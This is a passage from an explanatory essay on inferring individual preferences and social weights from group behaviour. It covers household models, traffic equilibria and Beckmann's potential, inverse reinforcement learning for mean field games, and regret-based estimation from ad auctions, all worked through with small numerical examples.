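The tram's share rises by a quarter, so Hana's weight must have risen by a quarter. Parking's share falls by a sixth, so Ivo's weight must have fallen by a sixth. If Hana's weight was w at the lower income, the new weights add up to 1 only if:

1.25 × w + (5/6) × (1 − w) = 1

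This gives w = 0.4, so the couple's weights were 0.4 and 0.6 at the lower income and are equal at the higher one. Hana spends 20 percent of her part on the tram (8 out of 40), Ivo spends half of his on parking (30 out of 60), and both spend the rest on food.

If we didn't know that Hana doesn't park and Ivo doesn't use the tram, other couples would fit the table equally well. In one such couple, the first member has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3 and spends 15 percent on the tram and 12.5 percent on parking, while the second spends 5 percent on the tram and 37.5 percent on parking. Cheaper parking would benefit the first member of this couple but not Hana.

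The recovery also fails if the weights are constant. Suppose the shares stayed at 8, 30 and 62 percent at both incomes. Hana might have a weight of 0.4 and spend 20 percent of her money on the tram, or a weight of 0.5 and spend 16 percent. So the learner can't recover the members' preferences and weights if the couple behaves like a single chooser. Chiappori and Ekeland find this ironic, since much of the research on households assumes that they behave this way.

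The example needs only two rows of data because it assumes a particular form of utility. The general theorem drops that assumption but requires the learner to know how demand responds to prices and income. Chiappori and Ekeland warn that a convenient formula can produce precise estimates even when many other models fit equally well.

### Changes that affect only power

A learner can also look for distribution factors, which are variables that affect a group's choices only by changing its members' weights. Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix used divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market as distribution factors. Where these favored women, wives worked less for pay and husbands worked more. Esther Duflo studied an extension of South Africa's pension program and found that its effect on children's health depended on whether a woman or a man received the pension.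 The recipient wouldn't matter if a household pooled its income and acted like one person.

Distribution factors, which are variables that affect only members' relative power, provide another test of efficiency. In an efficient couple, they can all affect spending only through the one relative weight, so they must change spending in the same proportions. If giving a pension to the wife moves twice as much money into food as into clothes, then a divorce law that shifts power must do the same. Such variables are hard to find. A new divorce law, for example, might also change what people want to save for.

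A city council that buys transport services could have distribution factors too. If a driver replaces a cyclist as chair of the transport committee while the budget and the residents stay the same, the change in purchases may show something about the committee's weights, though not directly about the residents' weights.

### Testing for efficiency without formulas

Three of the economists behind the Spanish study, Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen, extended Afriat's test to efficient groups. Their version needs only a finite list of prices and purchases. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) presents their method as IRL for several agents and suggests using it to detect whether radars or drones are coordinating. Other IRL methods for several agents usually assume that the agents are coordinating.

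The method looks for a way to divide each period's total among the members so that each person's part is consistent. Because the division is unknown, the method must also determine, for each person and each pair of periods, whether that person prefers one basket to the other. These yes-or-no choices make the problem a mixed-integer program, which is harder to solve than the linear program for one buyer.

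For Dora and Emil, the search can find the true division, in which each spends half the money in both weeks. But it can also find one in which one person takes all the tram rides and the other does all the parking. The tram rider's share of spending then falls from 80 percent in week 1 to 20 percent in week 2. Both divisions pass, although they lead to very different conclusions about who benefited from the price change.

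Partial records of who used what can rule out some divisions. If travel cards show that each member took at least three rides in week 1, the second division is impossible. *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* shows how to calculate bounds on each member's share of income, and finds that the bounds can be tight even without such records.

### Markets give more weight to the rich

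An ideal competitive market, with no market power and no effects on bystanders, is also efficient. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that its equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more euro.

Suppose a rich person consumes 90 euros' worth of goods and a poor person 10, and both have logarithmic utility. One more euro brings the rich person about 1/90 of a unit of utility and the poor person about 1/10. The market's implicit aggregation rule therefore gives the rich person's utility nine times the weight of the poor person's, or 0.9 against 0.1. With equal weights, the best division would give each of them 50 euros' worth.

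The exact weights depend on the assumed utility function. If utility were −1/c instead of log c, where c is consumption, the weights would be in the ratio 90² to 10², or about 0.99 and 0.01. We can't tell from these two people's purchases which function is right, because under both functions they prefer more to less. But if they share a utility function, and extra money matters less to someone who has more, the market gives the rich person more weight.

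These weights follow from who owned what before trading began, whether or not anyone endorses them. A different distribution of wealth would lead to different weights.

### Inferring weights from public decisions

Governments also redistribute money deliberately, and their decisions may be better evidence of how they weigh people's interests. Inverse-optimum methods find the weights that would make an existing tax system the best one available. Suppose that giving a poor household one more euro costs rich households 1.50 euros, because higher taxes discourage some work. If the government stops redistributing at this point, it acts as if one euro for the poor household is worth 1.50 euros for the rich ones. Nathaniel Hendren has used this reasoning to infer weights from a tax schedule.

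François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro applied the approach to France. Under some plausible assumptions about how much taxes discourage work, the weights on the richest taxpayers came out negative. Taken literally, negative weights mean that officials would want to make those taxpayers poorer even if nobody else gained. But the weights could also be negative because the tax system isn't optimal or because the assumptions about work are wrong. The method can't be used to determine which explanation is right, because it relies on the assumption that the system is optimal.

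Inferred weights may also be unreliable for comparing very different policies. At an optimum, a small reform that leaves the budget unchanged should have no net effect on weighted welfare. Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed applying this condition with weights that reflect ideas of fairness, such as how much someone would have worked without taxes. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) argues that these more flexible weights can lead to contradictory rankings.

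Officials deciding who gets help first may be favoring a group or helping those who benefit most. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separated these explanations for PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty program. They used experimental data to estimate how much the program improved each household's consumption, child health and school attendance. Then they looked for the weights that best explained the program's ranking of households.

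Indigenous households were more likely to get into the program, but they also benefited much more from it. Once the researchers accounted for the larger benefit, the ranking implied a weight for Indigenous households 11.7 percent lower than for other households. The implied weight was 5.7 percent higher for each additional household member and 32.8 percent lower if the head of the household had a high school education. The general preference for poorer, larger and less educated households matched the answers Mexican residents gave in a 2021 survey, which is some evidence that the weights weren't just the officials' own. But the method assumes that the program placed no value on outcomes the researchers left out. If it also aimed to improve housing, for example, the estimated weights could be wrong.

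Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, try to learn the form of the welfare function as well as the weights. They assume that a decision maker compares policies using a power mean:

M = (w₁ × u₁ᵖ + w₂ × u₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

The u's are individual utilities, the w's are weights that add up to 1, and p now stands for concern about inequality instead of prices. When p = 1, the rule is the ordinary weighted sum. As p falls, the worst-off people matter more, and in the limit only the worst-off person counts.

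Suppose a council chooses between a road that gives two residents utilities of 9 and 1, and a tram that gives them 4 each. With equal weights and p = 1, the road scores 5 and the tram scores 4. With p = 0.5, the square roots of 9 and 1 average 2, and squaring gives 4, so the two plans tie. If the council chooses the tram, the learner can conclude that p is at most 0.5, and further choices narrow the range.

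Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, with known weights, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. With unknown weights, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. They tested their algorithm using utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved with an American food charity. But they generated the decisions themselves from a p and weights they chose, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a known rule, not what the charity values.

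The method also needs everyone's utilities as input, on scales that are comparable between people. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) questions whether choices can supply these utilities, because identifying their distribution in a population requires unrealistically strong assumptions. It also considers planners who care about a quantile of welfare, such as the median, which a power mean can't represent. The same difficulties would arise in asking which welfare function an existing algorithm's decisions optimize, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes, partly to check whether the algorithm serves its stated goals.

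### Groups that waste what they have

Efficiency is a weaker assumption than a fixed aggregation rule, but it can still be false. The best-known evidence comes from Christopher Udry's 1996 study of farming households in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives often control separate plots. When both planted the same crop in the same year, the women's plots yielded less, partly because the household put less labor and fertilizer into them. Udry estimated that households lost about 6 percent of their output this way. Both spouses could have been better off if the household had moved some of these resources to the women's plots and shared the larger harvest.

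Richard Akresh later used a nationally representative survey and found that this result didn't hold throughout the country. Together with the spending tests, this suggests that efficiency is a reasonable approximation for some households and a poor one for others. Chiappori and Ekeland defend the assumption of efficiency as most plausible for people who know each other well and expect a long relationship. They accept that it excludes many situations in which people hide information or act without cooperating.

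The spending tests can detect some failures to cooperate, but not all. Valérie Lechene and Ian Preston studied couples in which each partner separately decides how much to contribute to shared goods. Such a couple's departure from symmetry can have as few as one pattern or as many as there are shared goods. An efficient couple has at most one, so two or more would be evidence against efficiency, but a couple with exactly one could still be uncooperative.

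Most city residents don't know each other and have no way to bargain over when to drive. If they jam a bridge and all arrive later than they could have, no positive weights make that the best available outcome. A learner that assumes efficiency may still find weights that fit the city's total purchases, because a group with more members than goods can always pass the test for efficiency.

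## Why strategic behavior does not reveal a shared objective

Drivers who jam a bridge can still behave, as a group, exactly like one person with a clear goal. The simplest example has two roads, like one Arthur Pigou analyzed in 1920.

### Two roads

Every morning, many people drive from a suburb to the city center. Road 1 is short but narrow. If a share x of the drivers uses it, the trip takes 60x minutes. Road 2 is long and wide and always takes 60 minutes. Each driver cares only about arriving quickly, and no single driver noticeably affects the traffic.

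As long as anyone uses road 2, road 1 takes less than 60 minutes, so the drivers on road 2 would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is therefore x = 1, where everyone takes road 1 and spends 60 minutes.

If the drivers split evenly, those on road 1 would need 30 minutes and those on road 2 would still need 60, for an average of 45. Half the drivers would gain and nobody would lose. No other split does better, because the average time is

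60x² + 60(1 − x)

and this is smallest at x = ½.

The equilibrium minimizes something else. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, describe how Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten found the right quantity in a 1956 book. Imagine the drivers joining an empty network one at a time, and write down how long the trip would take each of them at that moment. On road 1 these times climb steadily from 0 to 60x, so they average 30x, and a share x of the drivers contributes 30x². Road 2 contributes 60 minutes per driver as before. The sum is Beckmann's potential:

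30x² + 60(1 − x)

| Share of drivers on road 1 | Average travel time | Beckmann's potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| ½ | 45 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 |

The potential keeps falling until everyone is on road 1. Its slope is 60x − 60, the difference between the two travel times. Drivers consider only this difference when choosing a road. The slope of the average time is 120x − 60. The extra 60x is the delay that one more driver on road 1 causes for the others.

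### A perfect fit to a goal nobody has

Suppose a learner treats the city as one agent and watches it for a year. Roadworks change the travel time on road 2 from day to day. When road 2 takes T minutes, with T below 60, drivers divide between the roads until road 1 also takes T minutes, so the share of drivers on road 1 is x = T/60. When T is 30, half the drivers take each road and everyone spends 30 minutes.

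The learner assumes that the city minimizes travel time but may mind a minute on one road more than a minute on the other. It finds a perfect fit, because every day's traffic minimizes

½ × (total time spent on road 1) + (total time spent on road 2)

This is Beckmann's potential again, since 30x² is half of 60x². Every driver minds a minute equally on either road, but the learner infers that residents find a minute on road 1 half as unpleasant as a minute on road 2, as they might if road 1 were scenic. Another ten years of the same data would only strengthen this mistaken inference.

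In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) listed time, money, risk and the nuisance of congestion as things drivers weigh, and warned that the same traffic can fit more than one set of values. They added that predicting traffic doesn't always require knowing which set is right. That is true here, but the mayor also wants to know which policies are worth adopting.

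Suppose the mayor considers a toll on road 1 that drivers dislike as much as 30 extra minutes. Drivers would spread out until 60x + 30 = 60, which gives the even split. The learner predicts this correctly, because adding the toll to its objective also gives x = ½. But the city's score on the original objective worsens from 30 to 37.5, so the learner recommends against the toll, even though it makes the average trip 15 minutes shorter.

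This calculation assumes that the city returns the toll revenue to residents. Until it does, nobody is better off, because drivers on road 1 travel for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, while the rest still travel for 60. Half the drivers pay, so the revenue is worth 15 minutes per driver, which is the entire gain. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proposed tolls of this kind, which charge each driver for the delay they cause others. When drivers split evenly between the roads, that delay is 60 × ½ = 30 minutes.

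Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, drivers in equilibrium spend at most a third more time than necessary. The two-road network reaches that limit, as *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* notes. There is no limit if travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply. For example, if road 1 took 60x¹⁰ minutes, everyone would still take it and spend an hour, while the best split would average about 17 minutes. The learner would then conclude that a minute on road 1 is one eleventh as unpleasant as a minute on road 2.

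### Potential games

Many other games have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches strategies. The players then respond to incentives as if they shared one payoff, even though they may have a "considerable amount of conflict" (Yildiz, 2024, *Potential Games*). Yildiz's examples include competing firms and the prisoner's dilemma.

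Jana and Karl live on a narrow street, and each decides whether to drive or take the tram.

| Choices | Jana's payoff | Karl's payoff | Sum | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the tram | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only Jana drives | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Only Karl drives | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Both drive | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each gains 1 by driving, whatever the other does, so they both drive. The potential is the number of drivers, and it ranks the outcomes in the opposite order from the sum of their payoffs. A learner that fits a shared objective to their choices would infer that they want as many cars on the street as possible, though both would prefer none. Similarly, people may all use a platform that they wish did not exist.

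When a game has a potential function, the learner can always find an objective, because any outcome that maximizes the potential is an equilibrium. If the potential has several peaks, the players may settle on a lower one, and then the objective explains their behavior less well. Occasionally the potential is the right objective, for example when all the players have the same payoff.

Some games have no potential. Suppose a fare dodger chooses between two tram lines, and an inspector chooses which line to check. If both are on line A, the dodger gains by moving to line B. The inspector then gains by following to B, the dodger gains by returning to A, and the inspector gains by following again. Both are now back where they started. A potential would have to rise at each of these four steps and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

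Traffic can have the same problem. Boyce and colleagues explain that when traffic on one road slows traffic on another, Beckmann's approach works only if the effects are symmetric. If traffic on a main road delays a side street more than traffic on the side street delays the main road, the equilibrium generally no longer solves a minimization problem. Researchers have used a different method for such networks since about 1980.

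Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten were wary of reading a purpose into the minimization. They noted that equilibria in mechanics also minimize something, which had "occasionally given rise to some speculation about nature's grand design". A chain hung between two posts settles into the shape with the least energy, but that isn't evidence that the chain has a goal.

### Treating a crowd as one decision maker

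IRL can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale. Researchers often describe large populations as mean field games, in which each player responds to how all the others are distributed but is too small to affect that distribution. In equilibrium, each player's behavior is a best response to the distribution, and the distribution is the one that results when everyone behaves that way. The two-road city is a mean field game with a single step.

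*On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2018) compares equilibria in mean field games (MFGs) with what a central planner could achieve. In the paper's main case, people can do as well as the planner from every starting point only if moving one person from one place to another never changes the average cost to everyone else. Congestion usually violates this condition, and the losses can be larger when the effects on others are larger.

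Some equilibria are efficient. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (2023) cites a model of electric-car charging in which drivers acting alone do as well as they would under central control. According to *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (2017), a coordinator can design a game whose equilibrium approaches the social optimum as the population grows. The toll does this in the two-road example. But a learner can't assume that someone has designed the game this way.

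Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, in effect made that assumption. They argued that a mean field game can be reduced to a decision process with one decision maker, and they applied this to people who post about different topics on social media. The process has four parts:

- The state is the share of people posting on each topic.
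- The action is a table of probabilities, showing how likely people on each topic are to switch to each of the others.
- The reward is the average of everyone's rewards.
- The next state follows from the current shares and the table.

Standard IRL can then treat each day of the population's behavior as one demonstration. Yang and colleagues tested this on 406 Twitter users in Atlanta, whom they followed hourly from 9 a.m. to midnight on 27 days. They sorted each day's activity into 15 topics, ranked by popularity that morning. The learned reward was highest when most users were on popular topics and moving toward even more popular ones. On six days held back for testing, their predictions of where users would end up had 58 percent less error than a standard statistical forecast.

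This is good evidence that the model predicts posting, but not that users value popular topics. The learner in the two-road city also predicts traffic perfectly. Yang and colleagues wrote that the link between their learned rewards and anything the population optimizes needs more empirical study.

### Holding the crowd fixed

*Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the reduction to a single decision maker works only for fully cooperative populations, where everyone pursues the same average reward. A decision maker who controls everyone accounts for how each choice changes the crowd, whereas an individual takes the crowd as given. With two roads, the central decision maker would choose the even split, which drivers choosing for themselves never produce.

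Chen and colleagues call Yang's approach population-level IRL and propose individual-level IRL instead. Both look for a reward that makes a certain gap zero:

population-level gap = reward from the observed behavior − best average reward any crowd could get

individual-level gap = reward from the observed behavior − best reward one person could get in the observed crowd

We can test both methods on the drivers' true reward, which is −1 per minute of travel. The observed reward is −60, and the best possible crowd behavior would earn −45. The population-level gap is therefore −15, so that method rejects the true reward in favor of something like a preference for the scenic road. A single driver facing the observed traffic would spend 60 minutes on either road, so the individual-level gap is zero and that method accepts the true reward.

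The individual-level method first estimates the crowd by counting how many people are in each state at each time. For a candidate reward, it works backward from the last step to find the best response to that crowd. It then compares this response with what people did and adjusts the candidate to shrink the gap. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from an equilibrium, the true reward is among the solutions, but there may be others. For example, the traffic at x = 1 also fits drivers who like road 1 for its own sake.

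The comparison of methods used five simulated games with 100 agents each. In one, firms decide whether to invest in the quality of their product. Each point of quality raises a firm's own payoff by 0.03 per period, but each point of average quality lowers every firm's payoff by 0.2. Each firm therefore gains by investing, but all of them lose if they all invest. A population-level learner trained on widespread investment tends to infer that high average quality is good for the group.

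After learning a reward from ten plays of each game, the researchers changed the rules. They then calculated the best coordinated behavior under the learned reward and under the true one, and measured how far apart the two were, with zero meaning a perfect match. This test is close to what the mayor needs, because a planner would use the learned reward to choose a policy for new conditions.

| Game | Source of the observed behavior | Individual-level error | Population-level error |
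|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in quality | Equilibrium | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Malware spread | Equilibrium | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Equilibrium | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Cooperation | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Left-right choice | Cooperation | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The advantage is clear for investment, small for rock-paper-scissors, and less certain for malware, where the population-level results varied widely between runs. The errors also affect outcomes less than the table might suggest. In the malware game, a planner using the individual-level reward would do about 3 percent worse than the best possible, and one using the population-level reward about 6 percent worse. In the two cooperative games, the population-level reward led to slightly better outcomes on average.

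Chen and colleagues also simulated battles between two groups of 64 agents, and again the individual-level method was more accurate when the agents weren't fully cooperative. It also needed less data, because each play of a game with 100 agents gives it 100 demonstrations but gives the population-level method only one. But in all these tests the researchers knew the true reward and generated the behavior to fit their assumptions, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real commuters.

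### Newer methods and what they leave open

Later work mostly still holds the observed crowd fixed. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) explains that this avoids calculating the crowd each candidate reward would produce, which is intractable because the crowd and people's behavior depend on each other. The method also uses context variables to learn from demonstrations of different tasks.

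*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) allows more complicated rewards than most earlier methods, which use a weighted sum of fixed features, such as minutes and tolls. A weighted sum works badly if, for example, drivers' preferences reverse from one situation to another. In a simulated traffic game with such reversals, the more flexible method reproduced drivers' behavior with less than a tenth of the error of a simple weighted sum.

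Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to people who care about their long-run average reward instead of discounting the future, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. They too point out that Yang's reduction doesn't cover competitive populations. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, their method recovered behavior close to the original.

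Many rewards still fit the same behavior, so both groups choose the most random way of behaving that matches the observed averages. This gives a definite answer, but not necessarily the reward people actually have, and they mainly test whether the method reproduces behavior.

These methods also usually treat people as interchangeable, with one reward for everyone. If that is true, the learner can average people's rewards without choosing whose matter more. But a learner that assumes this can't discover whether people's rewards differ.

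### Detecting strategic interaction

Behavioral data sometimes can't distinguish a crowd from a single agent. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, use a proof that certain single agents are equivalent to mean field games. These agents have a concave objective, which means roughly that they get less out of something the more often they do it. For example, a courier who drives between the suburb and the center all day might dislike road 1 more the more often they use it. With the right numbers, the courier divides trips between the roads in exactly the same proportions as the city's drivers do, so a record of the shares alone can't show whether it came from the courier or the crowd.

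A city can usually do better by comparing travel times on the two roads, as long as road 1 slows down with traffic. Otherwise, drivers have no congestion to respond to. John Wardrop stated in 1952 that in equilibrium all the routes people use take equally long, and no unused route would be faster. Under central control, the times usually differ. For example, if road 2 takes 30 minutes, drivers acting alone spend 30 minutes on either road. A planner minimizing total travel time would send only a quarter of them down road 1, which would then take 15 minutes. Equal times day after day are therefore a sign that drivers are responding to one another. Unequal times are harder to interpret, because they could come from a planner, from tolls, or from drivers' preferences for particular roads.

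Another test uses changes that affect only some people. Suppose a fifth of the drivers stay home during the school holidays, and road 2 again takes 30 minutes. Drivers who respond to traffic will move to road 1 until it's as full as before, so the share of the remaining drivers who use it rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. If everyone had a favorite road, and the people who stay home were like the rest, the share would remain at 50 percent. The learner would still have to check that the drivers weren't just copying one another.

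These tests can show that people interact, but the scenic-road objective also passes them. To rule it out, the learner has to predict what happens when the roads themselves change. Suppose the city rebuilds road 1 so that it takes 20 + 20x minutes, and road 2 takes 30. A learner that counts minutes on road 1 at half weight predicts that everyone will take road 1. But drivers stop switching when 20 + 20x = 30, with half of them on each road. If the city can't experiment, it can fit both kinds of model to data from before an old road project and check which better predicts the traffic afterward.

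## Recovering individual payoffs from strategic behavior

To predict what drivers will do on a rebuilt road, a city needs to know what each of them gains and loses, because a single objective for the whole crowd can fail as soon as the road changes. Inverse game theory infers these individual payoffs from the way people respond to one another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the game: who the players are, what each can do, and what the learner already knows about the consequences, such as travel times.
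2. Assume something about how people play, for example that they are in equilibrium.
3. For each player, write down the inequalities that this assumption implies. Usually they require that the player's behavior was at least nearly as good as every alternative, given what the others did.
4. Find all the payoffs that satisfy the inequalities.

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that the inequalities are linear in the payoffs for two players with a limited number of actions. A computer can therefore quickly check whether candidate payoffs satisfy the inequalities, but too many candidates do.

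### Two commuters

Every morning, two neighbors, Lena and Milo, each take the tram or the bus without knowing what the other will do. The learner sees both take the tram every day and assumes they are in exact equilibrium. This gives one inequality for Lena. When Milo takes the tram, her payoff from the tram must be at least as high as her payoff from the bus. Milo's payoffs must satisfy the same inequality with the names swapped.

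If payoffs can be anything from 0 to 3, half of all possible payoff tables for Lena pass. Here are three, with the same payoffs for Milo:

| Possible game | Both on the tram | Alone on the tram | Alone on the bus | Both on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They like the tram | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| They like company, especially on the tram | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| They like company, especially on the bus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

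In the third game, both would be better off on the bus, but neither gains by switching alone. Replacing the tram with a bus would help them in this game and hurt them in the other two.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. A learner who sees both go after the stag can infer how two of each hunter's four payoffs compare, but the other two could have any value. Some payoffs that fit this behavior create equilibria the real game doesn't have, and others make one hunter chase the stag whatever the other does.

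A single agent's reward is ambiguous too, but every behavior that is optimal under a given reward is worth the same to that agent. In a game, different equilibria can be worth different amounts. In the second game above, riding the tram together and riding the bus together are both equilibria, one worth 3 to each commuter and the other worth 1. Even with the true payoffs, a learner couldn't predict with certainty which equilibrium the commuters would settle into after a month of tram repairs.

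Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only payoffs that explain every equilibrium of the real game. This would shrink the feasible set, but the learner has usually seen only one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

### Three assumptions about play

Now suppose that Lena takes the tram on 80 percent of days and Milo takes it on 75 percent, independently of each other. Let x be how much better the tram is than the bus for Lena, in euros, when Milo is on the tram, and let y be how much better it is when he is on the bus. Her average advantage from taking the tram is

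m = 0.75x + 0.25y

Lena chooses before she knows what Milo will do, so only m matters for her choice. What the learner can conclude about m depends on what it assumes about her:

| Assumption | Conclusion about m |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | 0 |
| Quantal response with a noise level of 0.20 euros | about 0.28 euros |
| Regret of at most 0.10 euros a day | between −0.125 and 0.50 euros |

In an exact equilibrium, someone who uses both options must get the same average payoff from each, or she would always take the better one. A learner that assumes exact equilibrium therefore concludes that Lena has no preference between the tram and the bus, although she takes the tram four times as often. It treats her 80 percent tram share as evidence about Milo's payoffs, because that has to be the share that keeps him indifferent.

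In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose noisily, picking better options more often but not always, and each responds to how the others actually behave, noise included. In the standard version, one option's average payoff advantage over another equals the noise level times the logarithm of the odds of choosing it, which here is 0.20 × ln(80/20) ≈ 0.28. The learner has to know the noise level or assume one. Doubling the assumed noise level doubles every payoff difference it infers.

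Regret is how much more Lena would have earned by always taking whichever option turned out to be better overall. Always taking the tram would have gained her m on the 20 percent of days when she took the bus. If her regret is at most 0.10 euros a day, then 0.2m ≤ 0.10, so m is at most 0.50. Always taking the bus would have gained her −m on the other 80 percent of days, so m is at least −0.125. The learner gets a range for m instead of an exact value, but it doesn't have to assume that behavior has stabilized or that Lena knows what Milo is likely to do. Many simple learning rules lead to low regret over time.

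Assuming exact equilibrium also makes the conclusion extremely sensitive to rare choices. If Lena takes the tram every day, the learner concludes only that m is at least 0. If she takes the bus one day in a thousand, it must conclude that m is exactly 0. A month of data can't distinguish these two cases, and Barbara and colleagues prove that no fixed amount of data is enough in general. The problem becomes manageable if people take each action they use with at least some minimum frequency.

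Allowing people to be slightly out of equilibrium also solves the problem, but the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/(tolerance × error²). Halving the tolerance for mistakes doubles the number needed, and halving the error the learner will accept in the payoffs quadruples it. Barbara and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate when the accepted error is small.

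### What advertisers' bids reveal

The main application of low regret has been online advertising. When someone uses a search engine, advertisers bid an amount per click for the spaces beside the results and pay only when somebody clicks. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, inferred what a click is worth to an advertiser without assuming equilibrium. Equilibrium is doubtful in this market because advertisers constantly change their ads and the search engine constantly runs experiments.

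Suppose a bakery kept changing its bid over a month. On average it got 100 clicks a day for 60 euros. The search engine has everybody's bids, so it can calculate what would have happened if the bakery had bid the same amount throughout:

| Bidding pattern | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| What the bakery did | 100 | 60 euros |
| A fixed high bid | 120 | 84 euros |
| A fixed low bid | 70 | 33 euros |

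If the bakery has no regret about not bidding high, the 20 extra clicks weren't worth the extra 24 euros, so a click is worth at most 1.20 euros. If it has no regret about not bidding low, the 30 clicks it would have lost were worth at least the 27 euros it would have saved, so a click is worth at least 0.90 euros. In general, the value v of a click must satisfy

v × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + allowed regret

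for every fixed bid the bakery could have made. With an allowed regret of 3 euros a day, the range widens to between 0.80 and 1.35 euros.

Nekipelov and colleagues calculate the set of all combinations of value and regret that fit an advertiser's bids. Although they don't assume equilibrium, their estimates improve with the number of auctions almost as fast as earlier estimates that assumed it, slower by only a logarithmic factor. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applies the method to frequent bidders in six markets and adds that the shape of the set can help show how an advertiser learns.

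In data from Microsoft's search auctions, advertisers typically bid well below the inferred value of a click, often by as much as 40 percent. Each account had some listings with almost no regret, but most listings had much more, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. Nobody could check the inferred values, because only the advertisers knew what a click was worth to them.

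In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2017), Noam Nisan and Gali Noti tested the regret method on laboratory ad auctions. They assigned each participant a value, so they could compare the method's estimates with the true values. The regret method was at least as accurate as methods that assume equilibrium. Participants with high values kept their regret low, but those with low values bid far too much, which can make a learner overestimate their values. In a second paper that year, Nisan and Noti assumed only that people are more likely to behave in ways that leave them with less regret. This version was more accurate than both the original regret method and the equilibrium methods, in the ad auctions and in a set of two-player laboratory games.

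The regret method works well here partly because each advertiser has only one unknown, the value of a click. The method also requires knowing what would have happened under every alternative. A city with good travel-time data can often work that out for commuters.

### Estimating drivers' costs from traffic counts

Sometimes the learner can count cars but can't measure how long trips take, or how costly drivers find them. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vishal Gupta and Ioannis Paschalidis showed how to estimate these costs in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization* (2015). For roads, they assume that traffic multiplies the cost of driving on an empty road by a factor g, which depends on how full the road is, and that the same g applies to every road.

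Suppose two routes lead to the same place. Without traffic, route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 15. As the morning gets busier, the city records how full each route is:

| Time | Route A, share of capacity | Route B, share of capacity | What equilibrium implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | 80% | 0%, as the first drivers start using it | 10 × g(0.8) = 15, so g(0.8) = 1.5 |
| 7:15 | 110% | 80% | 10 × g(1.1) = 15 × 1.5, so g(1.1) = 2.25 |
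| 8:00 | 130% | 110% | 10 × g(1.3) = 15 × 2.25, so g(1.3) ≈ 3.4 |

Drivers start using B when A has become just as slow, which gives the first point on the curve. The learner then combines each later observation with an earlier point to find a new one. This way, it learns how congestion slows traffic without timing any trips.

With real counts, no curve fits every observation exactly. Bertsimas and colleagues choose the curve that minimizes the difference between the total travel time of the trips people made and the total if everyone had taken the fastest route, with congestion held at its observed level. They also penalize curves with sharp bends. In simulations, they recovered the congestion curve well, and the penalty made predictions for new data considerably more accurate. Paschalidis and other colleagues later used the approach on roads in eastern Massachusetts to estimate how much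 time drivers lose by choosing routes independently.

A learner with this curve can avoid the mistake from the two-road example, where treating the city as one agent made a useful toll look harmful. The trip on route A gets 7.5 minutes longer as traffic rises from 80 to 110 percent of capacity. When the road is about full, one more driver therefore adds a total of about 25 minutes to the other drivers' trips, so the toll should be equivalent to about 25 minutes.

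But the calculation assumes that drivers care only about time. If A runs past a lake and drivers like the view, they'll keep using it even when it's slower than B, and the learner will underestimate how much traffic slows them down. The city could catch this error by timing a few trips.

### Why one pattern of behavior isn't enough

Lena's payoffs don't have as much structure as a driver's travel time. Quantal response gives a precise value for her average advantage, m, but many combinations of x and y produce the same average:

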